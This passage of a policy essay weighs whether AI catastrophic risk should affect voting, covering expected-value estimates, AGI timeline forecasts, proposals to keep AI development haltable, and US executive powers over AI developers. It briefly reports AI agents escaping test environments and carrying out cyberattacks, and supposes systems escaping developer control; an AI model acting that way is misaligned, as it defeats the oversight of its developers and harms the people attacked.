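A voter who thinks the choice of government will change the expected number of deaths by 80 million can discount that figure severely and still be left with a large number. Suppose doubts about bias leave her only 50.5% confident that she has identified the safer party. By the earlier formula, she should discount the figure by 99%, which leaves 800,000 deaths, still far more than most policies affect. Motivated reasoning and ordinary uncertainty about which party is safer therefore lower the weight of AI risk, but a large enough stake can make up for them. The same is true of competing duties for anyone who thinks that rights can yield in an emergency. The case for informing the winner lowers the value of campaigning, but it doesn't change which candidate is safer.

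An objection removes the argument's weight altogether only if it holds however large the stakes are. Complex cluelessness meets this condition if reasonable probabilities really do fall on both sides of 50%. A duty that nothing can override, such as never supporting a candidate who would commit a grave injustice, also meets it if only one of the candidates would do so. Huemer's passivity would meet it if our ignorance were complete. A rule of ignoring tiny probabilities would remove AI risk as a reason to vote, along with every other reason that depends on changing the result.

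## How large the effect could be: an estimate worked through

Much of the argument about acting on AI risk depends on whether the choice of government changes the chance of catastrophe by several percentage points, by a thousandth of a point or not at all. To get a figure for one term of office, add two things together:

effect = t × d + (1 − t) × l.

Here t is the chance that transformative AI arrives during the term, and d is the difference between the two governments in the chance of catastrophe if it does. If the AI arrives later, who governs during the term may still matter because of what that government leaves to later ones, and l is the difference this makes.

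The formula simplifies by using the same t whoever wins, although a government could lower t by slowing development or raise it by racing. The three inputs are already hard to estimate without giving each government its own t.

### The September 2024 estimate

The volunteers who campaigned for Harris put numbers on most of this. They gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving before 2032. If it did, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe by then at 30% under Harris and 35% under Trump, a gap that rested on their comparison of the candidates' traits. With these numbers, which they admitted were made up, the result is

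0.25 × (35 − 30) = 1.25 percentage points.

They then doubled it to 2.5 points to cover everything else the election might affect: survival if AGI came after 2032, nuclear war, pandemics, later elections and permanent totalitarian rule. They considered it conservative to assume that these together mattered as much as AGI before 2032. They offered no calculation for this, so the added half is even less well supported than the original estimate.

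The estimate also covers more than one term, because the volunteers applied the five-point gap to AGI arriving in any year before 2032. If the 25% is spread evenly over those years, a little over half of the 1.25 points comes from AGI arriving during the term. The rest is a guess about what happens after the term ends.

The volunteers had one outside check, a March 2024 survey in which 26 experts on AI safety and governance compared the expected value of the future under Biden and under Trump. The average answer was that it would be 25% greater under Biden, but the median was 9%, so a few people must have given very high answers. The survey shows that the volunteers' conclusion was not unusual in their field, but it is much weaker evidence that the conclusion was right, because the respondents had no more experience of an AI catastrophe than anyone else.

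### From a donation to a change in risk

The volunteers wanted to know whether to give money, so they also estimated what a donation would buy. They assumed that $2,000 would produce one extra net vote for Harris in a swing state, so $10 million would produce 5,000. Polls had Trump ahead by 1.7 points in Pennsylvania, and they used a bell curve around that margin to estimate the chance that 5,000 votes would reverse the result there. They multiplied this by a 35% chance that Pennsylvania would decide the election. They then lowered the answer because about three-quarters of the money would go to other states, where it would do less than half as much good.

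They concluded that $10 million had a 0.16% chance of changing who won, with a range from 0.11% to 0.46%. The reduction in risk is then

0.0016 × 2.5 = 0.004 percentage points.

(The figure of 0.008 points in the earlier comparison with briefings assumed that AGI arrives by 2032. Multiplying by the 25% chance that it does, and then doubling for other risks, gives 0.004.)

If the catastrophe killed everyone alive, 0.004 percentage points would be worth about 320,000 lives on average, or roughly $31 a life. Hardly any charity can claim to do as well, which is a reason to check the inputs carefully.

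The probability of changing the election is fairly well supported. Gelman, Silver and Edlin estimated the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 presidential election in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (2009). They multiplied the probability that the winner would need the voter's state by the probability that the state would be tied in that case. The result was 1 in 60 million for the average American and about 1 in 10 million for voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. The same method applied to forecasts for 2016 gave about 1 in 2 million for Pennsylvania and 1 in a million for New Hampshire, but 1 in a billion or less for the safest states.

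The volunteers' 0.16% works out to about 1 in 3 million per vote. Eric Neyman got nearly the same answer for Pennsylvania by another method in *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election* (2024). He used a published election forecast in which an extra point for Harris in Pennsylvania, or about 68,000 votes, raised her chance of winning the presidency by 2 percentage points. That is 1 in 3.4 million per vote. For a typical swing-state vote, he estimated 1 in 6 million.

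Neyman argued that a swing-state vote is less likely to decide an election than some people had inferred, because nobody knows beforehand which states will be decisive. They had reasoned that since several recent elections turned on fewer than 100,000 votes, each swing-state vote had something like a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the next one. A campaigner who followed the best forecasts in August 2016 might have gone to New Mexico, Nevada and New Hampshire, but Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin settled the election.

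A general argument also suggests that the number isn't far smaller. Toby Ord's *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) proves that when a contest isn't a foregone conclusion, the chance that one vote decides it can't be much lower than one in the number of voters. The proof assumes only that the probabilities of the possible vote shares rise to a single peak and then fall. It covers elections with one level, so it fits the vote within a state better than the presidential election as a whole.

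Recounts and courts might settle any result that close, as critics often object, but that wouldn't change the probability of casting a decisive vote much. One more vote can also determine whether a result goes to a recount, so the possibility of a recount mainly changes which vote is decisive.

Estimates for the closest states therefore differ by a factor of ten or so, partly because some elections were closer than others. A week before the 2024 vote, with the polls still close, Neyman redid his calculation and got about 1 in a million. The price of a vote is also uncertain, but mostly within a factor of two or three; Neyman guessed $1,000. He said he would be surprised if his figure for Pennsylvania was wrong by more than a factor of five. But he wrote that his estimates of how much good a Harris victory would do could be off by a factor of a hundred and "may even have the wrong ...".

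### What the result rests on

The volunteers' 1.25 points shrink for a voter who is unsure which candidate is safer. If q is the probability that she has picked the safer one, the 1.25 points are multiplied by (2q − 1), as in the discussion of cluelessness. This leaves 0.75 points at 80% confidence, 0.25 at 60% and nothing at 50%.

The volunteers' five-point gap may already include this discount. They didn't say whether it was a guess about how much safer Harris would be, assuming she was safer at all, or an average that allowed for the possibility that Trump was safer. If it was an average, discounting it again would be double-counting. But with only 60% confidence in the sign, an average of five points would require a true gap of 25 points one way or the other, which is a huge difference for a president to make to a risk of about 30%.

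One commenter on the post thought the 30% and 35% were the weak point and asked how wide the volunteers' confidence intervals were. The commenter's own guesses were much less certain. If the figures were 20% for one candidate and 50% for the other, the case for Harris would be overwhelming, but the commenter knew too little to rule out the reverse. The volunteers' formula gives 7.5 points in favour of Harris in the first case and 7.5 in favour of Trump in the second. The commenter also asked whether the figures were just "vibes" and, if so, why anyone should trust them, and wanted a principled way to discount an argument that depended on them.

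The complaint seems fair, since the difference between 30% and 35% is smaller than the uncertainty in either number. But the difference could still be meaningful, because most of what makes the risk hard to estimate, such as how difficult alignment is, would be the same under both presidents. Similarly, a doctor may not know whether a patient's chance of recovery is 40% or 70% and still be confident that smoking will lower it. The doctor can rely on studies of smokers, though, and there are no comparable studies of presidents during the arrival of AGI.

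The gap also depends on how dangerous AGI is thought to be. By the volunteers' figures, the risk is about a sixth higher under Trump than under Harris. Someone who accepts that proportion but puts the risk under Harris at 1% gets a gap of 0.17 points. Multiplying by the 25% chance that AGI arrives gives an effect of about 0.04 points. That is a thirtieth of the original estimate, with no disagreement about the candidates.

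### Arrival forecasts set against terms of office

Forecasters have published a lot since 2024 on only one of the inputs, the chance that transformative AI arrives, but they are forecasting different things.

The earliest milestone is the automated coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. In a later AI Futures Project update, a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave it a 60% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

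Full automation of AI research is harder, since it also requires deciding what to investigate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of this by the end of 2028, three weeks before Trump's term ends, at a bit below 30%. The previous estimate was about 15%. (SWE stands for software engineering.)

AGI should come later still, but how much later depends on the definition. Contributors to Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave it a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). A panel of experts and experienced forecasters assembled by the Forecasting Research Institute has a median forecast of 2050. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), points out that the panel used a strict definition, under which AGI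 has to outdo the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it.

The table sets these forecasts against the presidential terms. It reads "by 2029" and "by 2033" as meaning before January of those years.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Before January 2029 | January 2029 to January 2033 | Later or never |
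|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo (April 2026) | Automated coder | More than 50% | Less than 50% | Less than 50% |
| Lifland (April 2026) | Automated coder | Less than 50% | Contains the median | Less than 50% |
| Halstead | Automated coder | Less than 60% | Not given | 20% to 40% |
| Metaculus contributors | AGI | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AGI, strict definition | Not given | Not given | More than 50% |

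On the Metaculus figures, a five-point gap between governments amounts to 1.25 points in the current term and another 1.25 in the next. The volunteers gave AGI only a 25% chance before 2032, so using the newer forecast in their calculation roughly doubles the result. If a slower forecast gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving in a given term, the effect for that term would be 0.25 points. One contributor to an effective altruist forum thinks AGI by the end of 2032 is less likely than an independent candidate winning the presidency, with odds of perhaps 1 in 5,000. On that view, the effect is less than a thousandth of a point.

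Expecting AGI sooner doesn't always make the next election matter more, because a vote in 2028 cannot change who governs before January 2029. For someone who expects AGI in 2027, the 2028 election comes too late to affect the first decisions, and for someone who expects it in 2050, it comes too early. On t alone, the next president matters most to people who expect AGI between 2029 and 2033. In early 2026 that included the *AI 2027* team, who had written a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that they found progress to be about two-thirds as fast as they had described, and moved their likely date for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. In April they brought their medians forward by about a year and a half, which would push the early part of that range into Trump's term.

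The AI Futures Project has clarified that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. That is a sensible way to forecast technology, but it leaves out government intervention, which is central to whether it matters who governs. Anyone who puts these dates into the formula should treat them as the earliest plausible ones and allow for the chance that politics delays them.

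Recent experience partly favours the forecasters who expected faster progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that things they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. This is a reason to discount the slowest forecasts somewhat. But 18 months of progress is a weak test of anyone's ability to predict when AI will match top professionals at nearly everything, because the last few obstacles may not resemble the earlier ones.

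Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society, so even a correct date for AGI would not be a date for transformative AI. As summarised in Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, Ezra Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public about AI up to 2030. No group except people in the AI industry expected the economy to grow by more than 4% a year, even if AI progressed rapidly. Growth of 4% a year would be very good for a rich country, but it would not be another industrial revolution.

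For catastrophic risk, however, when the capability arrives may matter more than when the economy changes. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* predicts that superhuman AI will probably exist before human-level AI has finished spreading through society. AI systems might then escape control while most offices still looked much as they do now. But a seizure of power that relied on replacing soldiers and officials would have to wait until governments had installed the systems. The right value of t therefore depends partly on which catastrophe is being considered.

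### What an early term leaves to later ones

If transformative AI arrives after 2033, the current government and the next one can still affect the risk through l. Peter Barnett (2026), Scher's co-author, explains how in *The Closing Window*. He asks whether governments that one day decide to restrain AI will still be able to.

He starts from a plan in which countries would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, restrict research that would make the limit useless, and verify one another's compliance. The plan focuses on training because training is much easier to control than use. It may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it.

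Barnett then lists fifteen ways to lose this option, in four groups. Chips may spread too widely to track. The limit on training may stop working if developers learn to train capable models with less computing power or across many small sites. Somebody may build a catastrophically dangerous model, and then no country could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy, since even the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte. Politics may also get in the way if society comes to depend on AI, AI companies become too powerful, or relations between the United States and China collapse.

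The second of these may happen even if nobody acts recklessly. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 after one four-year presidential term. If the fastest rate somehow lasted that long, a single chip would be more than enough. A limit that is easy to enforce now could therefore be unenforceable by the time the next president takes office.

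How much one presidential term can matter depends partly on how hard each development would be to undo, which Barnett also rates. He considers four of the fifteen reversible, and three of those are political: company influence, refusal to accept international inspections, and unwillingness to punish violations. A new president could change course on any of these, for example by reopening talks that a predecessor had abandoned. The five he rates as almost impossible to reverse are all technical: better training methods, new kinds of AI, and the creation, release or independent spread of dangerous models. A new president could not erase knowledge of a training method or recover a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

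Nobody can say when any of these options will be lost. There is no agreed threshold for how many untracked chips are too many, and no reliable way to tell how dangerous a model will be before someone trains it. Barnett therefore wants governments to act early on steps that cost relatively little. They could require new chips to report their location, discourage direct chip sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power remotely instead, and keep chip-making equipment in a few countries. They could also require developers to report what their systems can do, and start exchanging information with rivals. None of these steps would halt AI, and a government could take them without believing that a halt will ever be necessary.

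To see how much the inheritance might be worth, suppose that transformative AI has a 75% chance of arriving after the term. Suppose also that one government is 20 points more likely than the other to preserve the option of restraint, that a later government would want to use the option 30% of the time, and that using it would lower the chance of catastrophe by 20 points. Then

0.75 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.9 percentage points.

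These numbers are invented, as the volunteers' were, but the result is not far below their estimate of 1.25 points for AGI before 2032. A term can matter a good deal even if nothing dramatic happens during it.

People who expect alignment to be easy will see less value in preserving the ability to impose a halt, and others will worry about giving governments the means to watch every large computer. More importantly for this estimate, *The Closing Window* discusses governments in general. It gives good reasons to think an early term could matter, but no reason to think Republicans and Democrats would differ by 20 points, or at all, in how likely they are to preserve the ability to impose a halt.

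## What powers a government has over AI developers

Every estimate of this kind assumes that the winner of an election can do something about AI. Herd's claim that a president can do so without a new law draws on a 2026 post, *How the American Executive Could Control AI Companies*. Lawyers who have studied the question are more doubtful. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), concludes that the executive's existing powers are not enough to fully oversee the hardware, creation and spread of advanced AI.

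Both can be right, because a president can do a lot to one company in one week, as Trump did in 2026, and still lack the authority to set up a lasting system of control.

### Orders to supply

The Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War law, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. How much he can demand of an AI company depends on which part of the law he uses, as Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). The mildest part lets the government collect information. Biden's executive order on AI used it to make developers report on safety, training runs and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), until Trump revoked the order. Another part, which the government uses routinely, lets it buy what a company already sells ahead of other customers.

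The strongest part of the Defense Production Act lets the US president make a company accept a contract. It also lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks defence requires. The government used this allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, but has barely used it since, so nobody knows how broad it is.

Rozenshtein considers a case in which the Pentagon demands that Anthropic supply its model, Claude, without the contractual limits on its use. The Pentagon could say that it was buying the same product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that it sells no such product to anyone, and that the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

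Anthropic would have a stronger case if the Pentagon told it to retrain Claude without its restrictions, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The company could also argue that the order violated the First Amendment by forcing it to express values it rejects. Courts have also become suspicious of presidents who claim vast powers under vague laws. Under the major questions doctrine, Congress has to grant such powers clearly. The Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

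These are all powers to make a company supply something, so they are poorly suited to a president who wants a developer to stop. The president might try to allocate a developer's computing power to some other use, but that would rely on the least tested part of the Act. The president also could not use the Act to take over a company. The original Act let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

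Presidents of both parties have still found the Act useful. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls it "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that dislikes such intervention, but the examples support him. Biden used the Act to subsidise clean energy, Trump used it for natural gas, and both called this national defence.

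### Foreign threats and secrets

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also lists the International Emergency Economic Powers Act among the laws a White House could use on AI. The act lets a president who declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. Trump in 2021 and Biden in 2023 both relied on it in orders meant to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. It would be much harder to use against an American developer that trains a model in the United States for American users. When the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's tariffs, which rested on the same act, it showed that it will not treat the act as a general power to run the economy.

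The US government can also classify information that it owns, produces or controls, which may include a developer's work for the Pentagon but not research that the company pays for itself. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that classifying private AI research would be a classic prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs. American courts very rarely allow such bans. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, although they also regard limits on releasing open models as a form of prior restraint.

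Mark and Scher conclude that the authority has to come from Congress, and they suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. Under that law, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment it exists, whoever thought of it. In 1979 the government used the law to get a court order stopping a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Even a strong secrecy law may therefore fail once enough people know the secret. Both researchers want the government to restrain dangerous AI, which makes their doubts about its present powers somewhat more credible.

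### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government can also pressure a company by refusing to buy from it. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Its terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

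The Pentagon had accepted these terms, but in January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that all its AI contracts permit any lawful use. Anthropic refused. On 24 February Hegseth threatened to use the DPA, and three days later he and Trump announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national defence and the other that it was essential.

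In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. It ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, and the two courts disagreed, largely because Congress had worded the laws differently.

Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". In late March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Anthropic's designation under this law. DW reported her view that the government could choose not to use Anthropic's products but seemed to be punishing the company for criticising it. Her order did not require the government to buy anything, according to Taft's *Federal Court Enjoins Trump Administration’s Anthropic Ban for Government Contractors*. On 27 August the court set the designation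 aside, finding that a supplier who enforces its contract in good faith is not an adversary. It also held that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out.

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation under this law, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. They did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court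 Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but they thought the law concerned what Anthropic did and not why. Trump had nominated both judges in the majority, and George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, had nominated the dissenter.

Anthropic won one case but lost the other, so it remains barred from Pentagon work, though not from work for the rest of the federal government. By 13 November the company had challenged the September ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

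If the ruling stands, a company that wants defence contracts has a reason not to train refusals into its models, including refusals that might hinder a coup. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way. A different defence secretary could use the same law to exclude a developer suspected of building hidden loyalties into its models, so the law's effect on safety depends on who uses it.

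### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic's other clash with the government in 2026 involved a different power and affected many more people. On 12 June the company switched off Claude Fable 5, launched that month, and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports that an export control directive required the company to suspend access for foreign nationals, whether they were in the United States or abroad. Anthropic said this included its own foreign employees. The government had not ordered a general shutdown, but Anthropic cut off everyone to be sure of complying, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which users were American.

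The directive cited national security authorities. According to Anthropic's statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic shut off the models the same day, before a court could have considered whether the order was lawful. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. Hong was able to test Fable 5.2 later in the year, so the directive did not end the Fable line.

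This is the clearest case of the executive taking a frontier model off the market, and it took a few hours. But the directive restricted who could use two finished models. It did not order Anthropic to stop training new ones, and a company could obey a similar order while building something more dangerous for internal use. That is a serious gap for someone worried about loss of control, because a system might escape its developers before they released it.

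If a president can do this to one company, others may comply without being forced. In May, before the Fable order, sources at leading developers were already saying their companies were cooperating with the White House to avoid harsher measures, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed that month to let the Commerce Department test powerful models.

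In June Trump issued an order on AI that presented the government's arrangement with developers as voluntary cooperation. Just Security sees the order as typical of how his administration regulates, by forming alliances with private companies and controlling the movement of goods, money and information. The Center for American Progress says that Trump has created the functional equivalent of a licensing system, largely in secret and without explicit authority from Congress. The think tank opposes Trump, but Leicht's *Locked Down* also describes officials limiting access to frontier models and refusing to publish their framework for doing so. Leicht attributes this to improvisation more than malice.

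LawAI had thought that a president should not create a licensing system on his own and would almost never do so. It was describing what the law supports. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may comply with demands that go well beyond that, and if it never sues, no judge decides whether the government had the power to make them.

### The FTC's demands for documents

Agencies can also investigate AI developers. On 30 September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that their AI agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

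Two weeks later the FTC sent the two companies civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* said the agency also planned to question the companies' top executives.

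A subpoena can bring out facts a developer would rather keep private, but it doesn't stop the developer from building or releasing a model. To force changes, the FTC would have to show that the developer had broken the law, for instance by misleading customers about its safeguards. Consumer law is poorly suited to some of the dangers, because a company could describe its product honestly and still lose control of it.

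The FTC's leaders decide what it asks about. In January 2024, under Biden, the agency ordered Anthropic, OpenAI and three of their large investors to provide information within 45 days, but its questions concerned investments and competition. Part of the change in its questions since then is surely due to the cyberattacks, which had not yet happened. The FTC's current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force, so the president may have some influence over how hard the agency presses AI developers.

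### What holds a president back

Anthropic's experience shows that courts are powerful but slow. Judge Lin stopped one designation within weeks, but the final rulings came about six months after the Pentagon acted. According to press accounts of METR's results, the length of task that AI can finish roughly triples in that time. A court can still undo a designation after six months, but it can do much less about a decision that let someone build or release a dangerous system in the meantime.

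Congress has more control over the DPA than its difficulty in passing laws might suggest. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and the president can't keep them by using his veto. They lapsed temporarily in October and November 2025, after which Congress extended them to January 2026 and again to September. A draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) put a further extension in this autumn's stopgap funding law, which runs to 11 December, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. The Democratic majorities that take over in January could demand limits in exchange for the next renewal.

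Some limits already have support from both parties. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would restrict the compulsory parts of the Defense Production Act to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says this could reduce the president's discretion. How much is unclear, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026) also found that some members of Congress were uneasy about the executive's growing control over private companies, including its treatment of Anthropic.

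States can act whether or not the president approves. Quartz (2026) reported that California, New York, Illinois and Minnesota had advanced or passed requirements for AI, although the White House wanted federal rules to replace state laws. In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. State action may restrain a reckless developer when the federal government won't, but it gives a company little protection from the Pentagon.

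Companies have some bargaining power because the government wants what they make. The government needed 180 days to remove Claude, and a company with many private customers can afford to lose a defence contract. But rival developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had also accepted them for classified work, which left Anthropic isolated. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warned that blacklisting Anthropic would show other companies what the government was willing to do. Developers would be in a much stronger position if they all refused the same demand, but competition between them makes that harder.

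The government is also short of people who understand frontier models, partly because developers pay far more than the civil service. This shortage would barely affect its ability to switch a model off, but would make it much harder to supervise a training run. If the government ordered a developer to retrain a model, it would have to rely on the engineers who had objected to the order.

### Brussels and Beijing

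In the European Union, the power to stop a model belongs mainly to the European Commission. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and require developers to restrict them or withdraw them from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The developer has a right to be heard and can appeal to the EU's courts, so a contested case would probably take months. The Commission cannot order an American developer to stop training a model in America, though the threat of losing European customers might influence the developer.

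In China, the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, can order a company to suspend a public AI service under rules that took effect in August 2023. Those rules exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public, but the Communist Party has many informal ways to influence such research. The regulator can act within days. The taxi-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. The regulator announced an investigation on 2 July and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app on 4 July.

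The American executive acted at least as quickly on Fable 5. The United States and China differ more in what a company can do afterwards. Anthropic publicly criticised its own government, sued it twice and won once, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese developer doing the same. The argument that an autocracy could halt AI sooner needs qualifying, because a president can also suspend a model in an afternoon if he finds a suitable legal power, though he may later have to defend the decision in court.

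### What discretion does to the stakes

It matters more who is president when the president has more discretion. A law requiring the government to test every frontier model and block any that failed would produce similar results under most presidents. Under the powers the government used in 2026, by contrast, officials chose which company to act against and when, and in the case of Fable they gave hardly any reasons.

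This is evidence for the view that who governs can have a large effect, but it is no argument for giving presidents more power. Suppose that with complete power over developers, a careful president would lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and an abusive one would raise it by 3. Let p be the share of that power which the office provides, from 0 to 1, and suppose the effects grow in proportion. The difference between the two presidents is then

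2p + 3p = 5p.

If each is equally likely to win, the average change in risk is

(−2p + 3p) / 2 = +0.5p.

With these invented numbers, extra power makes the election matter more and the country less safe. If the careful president had a 70% chance of winning, the average change in risk would be 0.3 × 3p − 0.7 × 2p = −0.5p, so extra power would lower the risk.

Some powers are easier to abuse than others. A duty to report safety tests gives a bad president little besides information. An unexplained order to cut off a model lets him reward friends and punish critics, even if a good president could use it to prevent a disaster. A president who wants AI for the armed forces can also cite the DPA and the September ruling, but one who wants to halt a dangerous training run has no comparable statute and would probably need Congress. Until that changes, electing a cautious president may do less for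 safety than Herd hopes, and a reckless one could still do a lot of harm.

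## What research on past leaders, parties and governments shows

No government has yet held office while transformative AI arrived, so the closest evidence is how past leaders, parties and governments affected outcomes such as economic growth, war and famine. The main difficulty is that power doesn't change hands at random. American presidents are more likely to lose office in a recession, and coups are rarer when the economy is doing well. If growth improves under a new leader, it might have improved anyway.

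### Leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents. A heart attack or a plane crash can come at any point in the economic cycle, so the timing of the change is close to random. For the 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000 with enough data, they compared the country's economic growth in the five years before the death with growth in the five years after.

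Economic growth changed sharply after some leaders died. China's income per person grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year after he died in 1976. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986.

Growth fluctuates in any case, so Jones and Olken tested whether it changed more around these deaths than chance would predict. Let J be the variance of the changes they observed, divided by the variance they would expect from ordinary fluctuations. If leaders made no difference, J would be about 1, but it came out at 1.312. Growth in these countries typically varied by about 6 percentage points from year to year. The effect of having a leader one standard deviation above average, which means better than about five in six leaders, is then

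6 × √((1.312 − 1) / 5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points a year.

That would make a country about 16% richer after ten years. As a check, Jones and Olken repeated the test as though each leader had died five or six years earlier, and found nothing unusual.

The effect was larger in autocracies, at 2.1 points, and strongest where the ruler had no legislature or political parties. In democracies, growth changed no more than it would by chance (J = 1.000). But the sample included only 22 deaths of leaders in democracies and nine of autocrats who ruled without parties, so these comparisons are less reliable than the main result.

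This evidence shows how much leaders affect growth, but not which leaders improve it. On average, growth neither rose nor fell when a leader died, because some successors were better and others were worse. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate each national leader's contribution to growth, but could distinguish few of the contributions from chance. Economists with decades of data can rarely tell which leaders were good for growth, so voters should be modest about predicting which candidate would handle AI better.

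### Leadership or luck

A leader who happens to serve during a good decade usually gets the credit for it. To correct for this, Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, shuffled the order in which each country's leaders served from 1876 to 2010, keeping the length of each leader's time in office the same, and repeated this a thousand times. If leaders made no difference, the real order should fit the growth figures no better than a typical shuffled one. It fitted better than all but three of the thousand.

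Berry and Fowler estimate that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual economic growth, nearly the same as Jones and Olken found by a different method. They also found little sign of an effect in countries that had always been democracies, but leaders did matter in countries that had switched between democracy and autocracy. That finding is relevant to fears that a president will weaken American institutions.

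The result for democracies has two possible explanations. Courts, legislatures and voters may prevent a leader from doing much good or harm, or democracies may choose leaders of fairly similar quality, in which case an unusually bad one could still do a lot of damage. The result is also disputed, because Easterly and Pennings found that leaders' effects varied at least as much in democracies as in autocracies.

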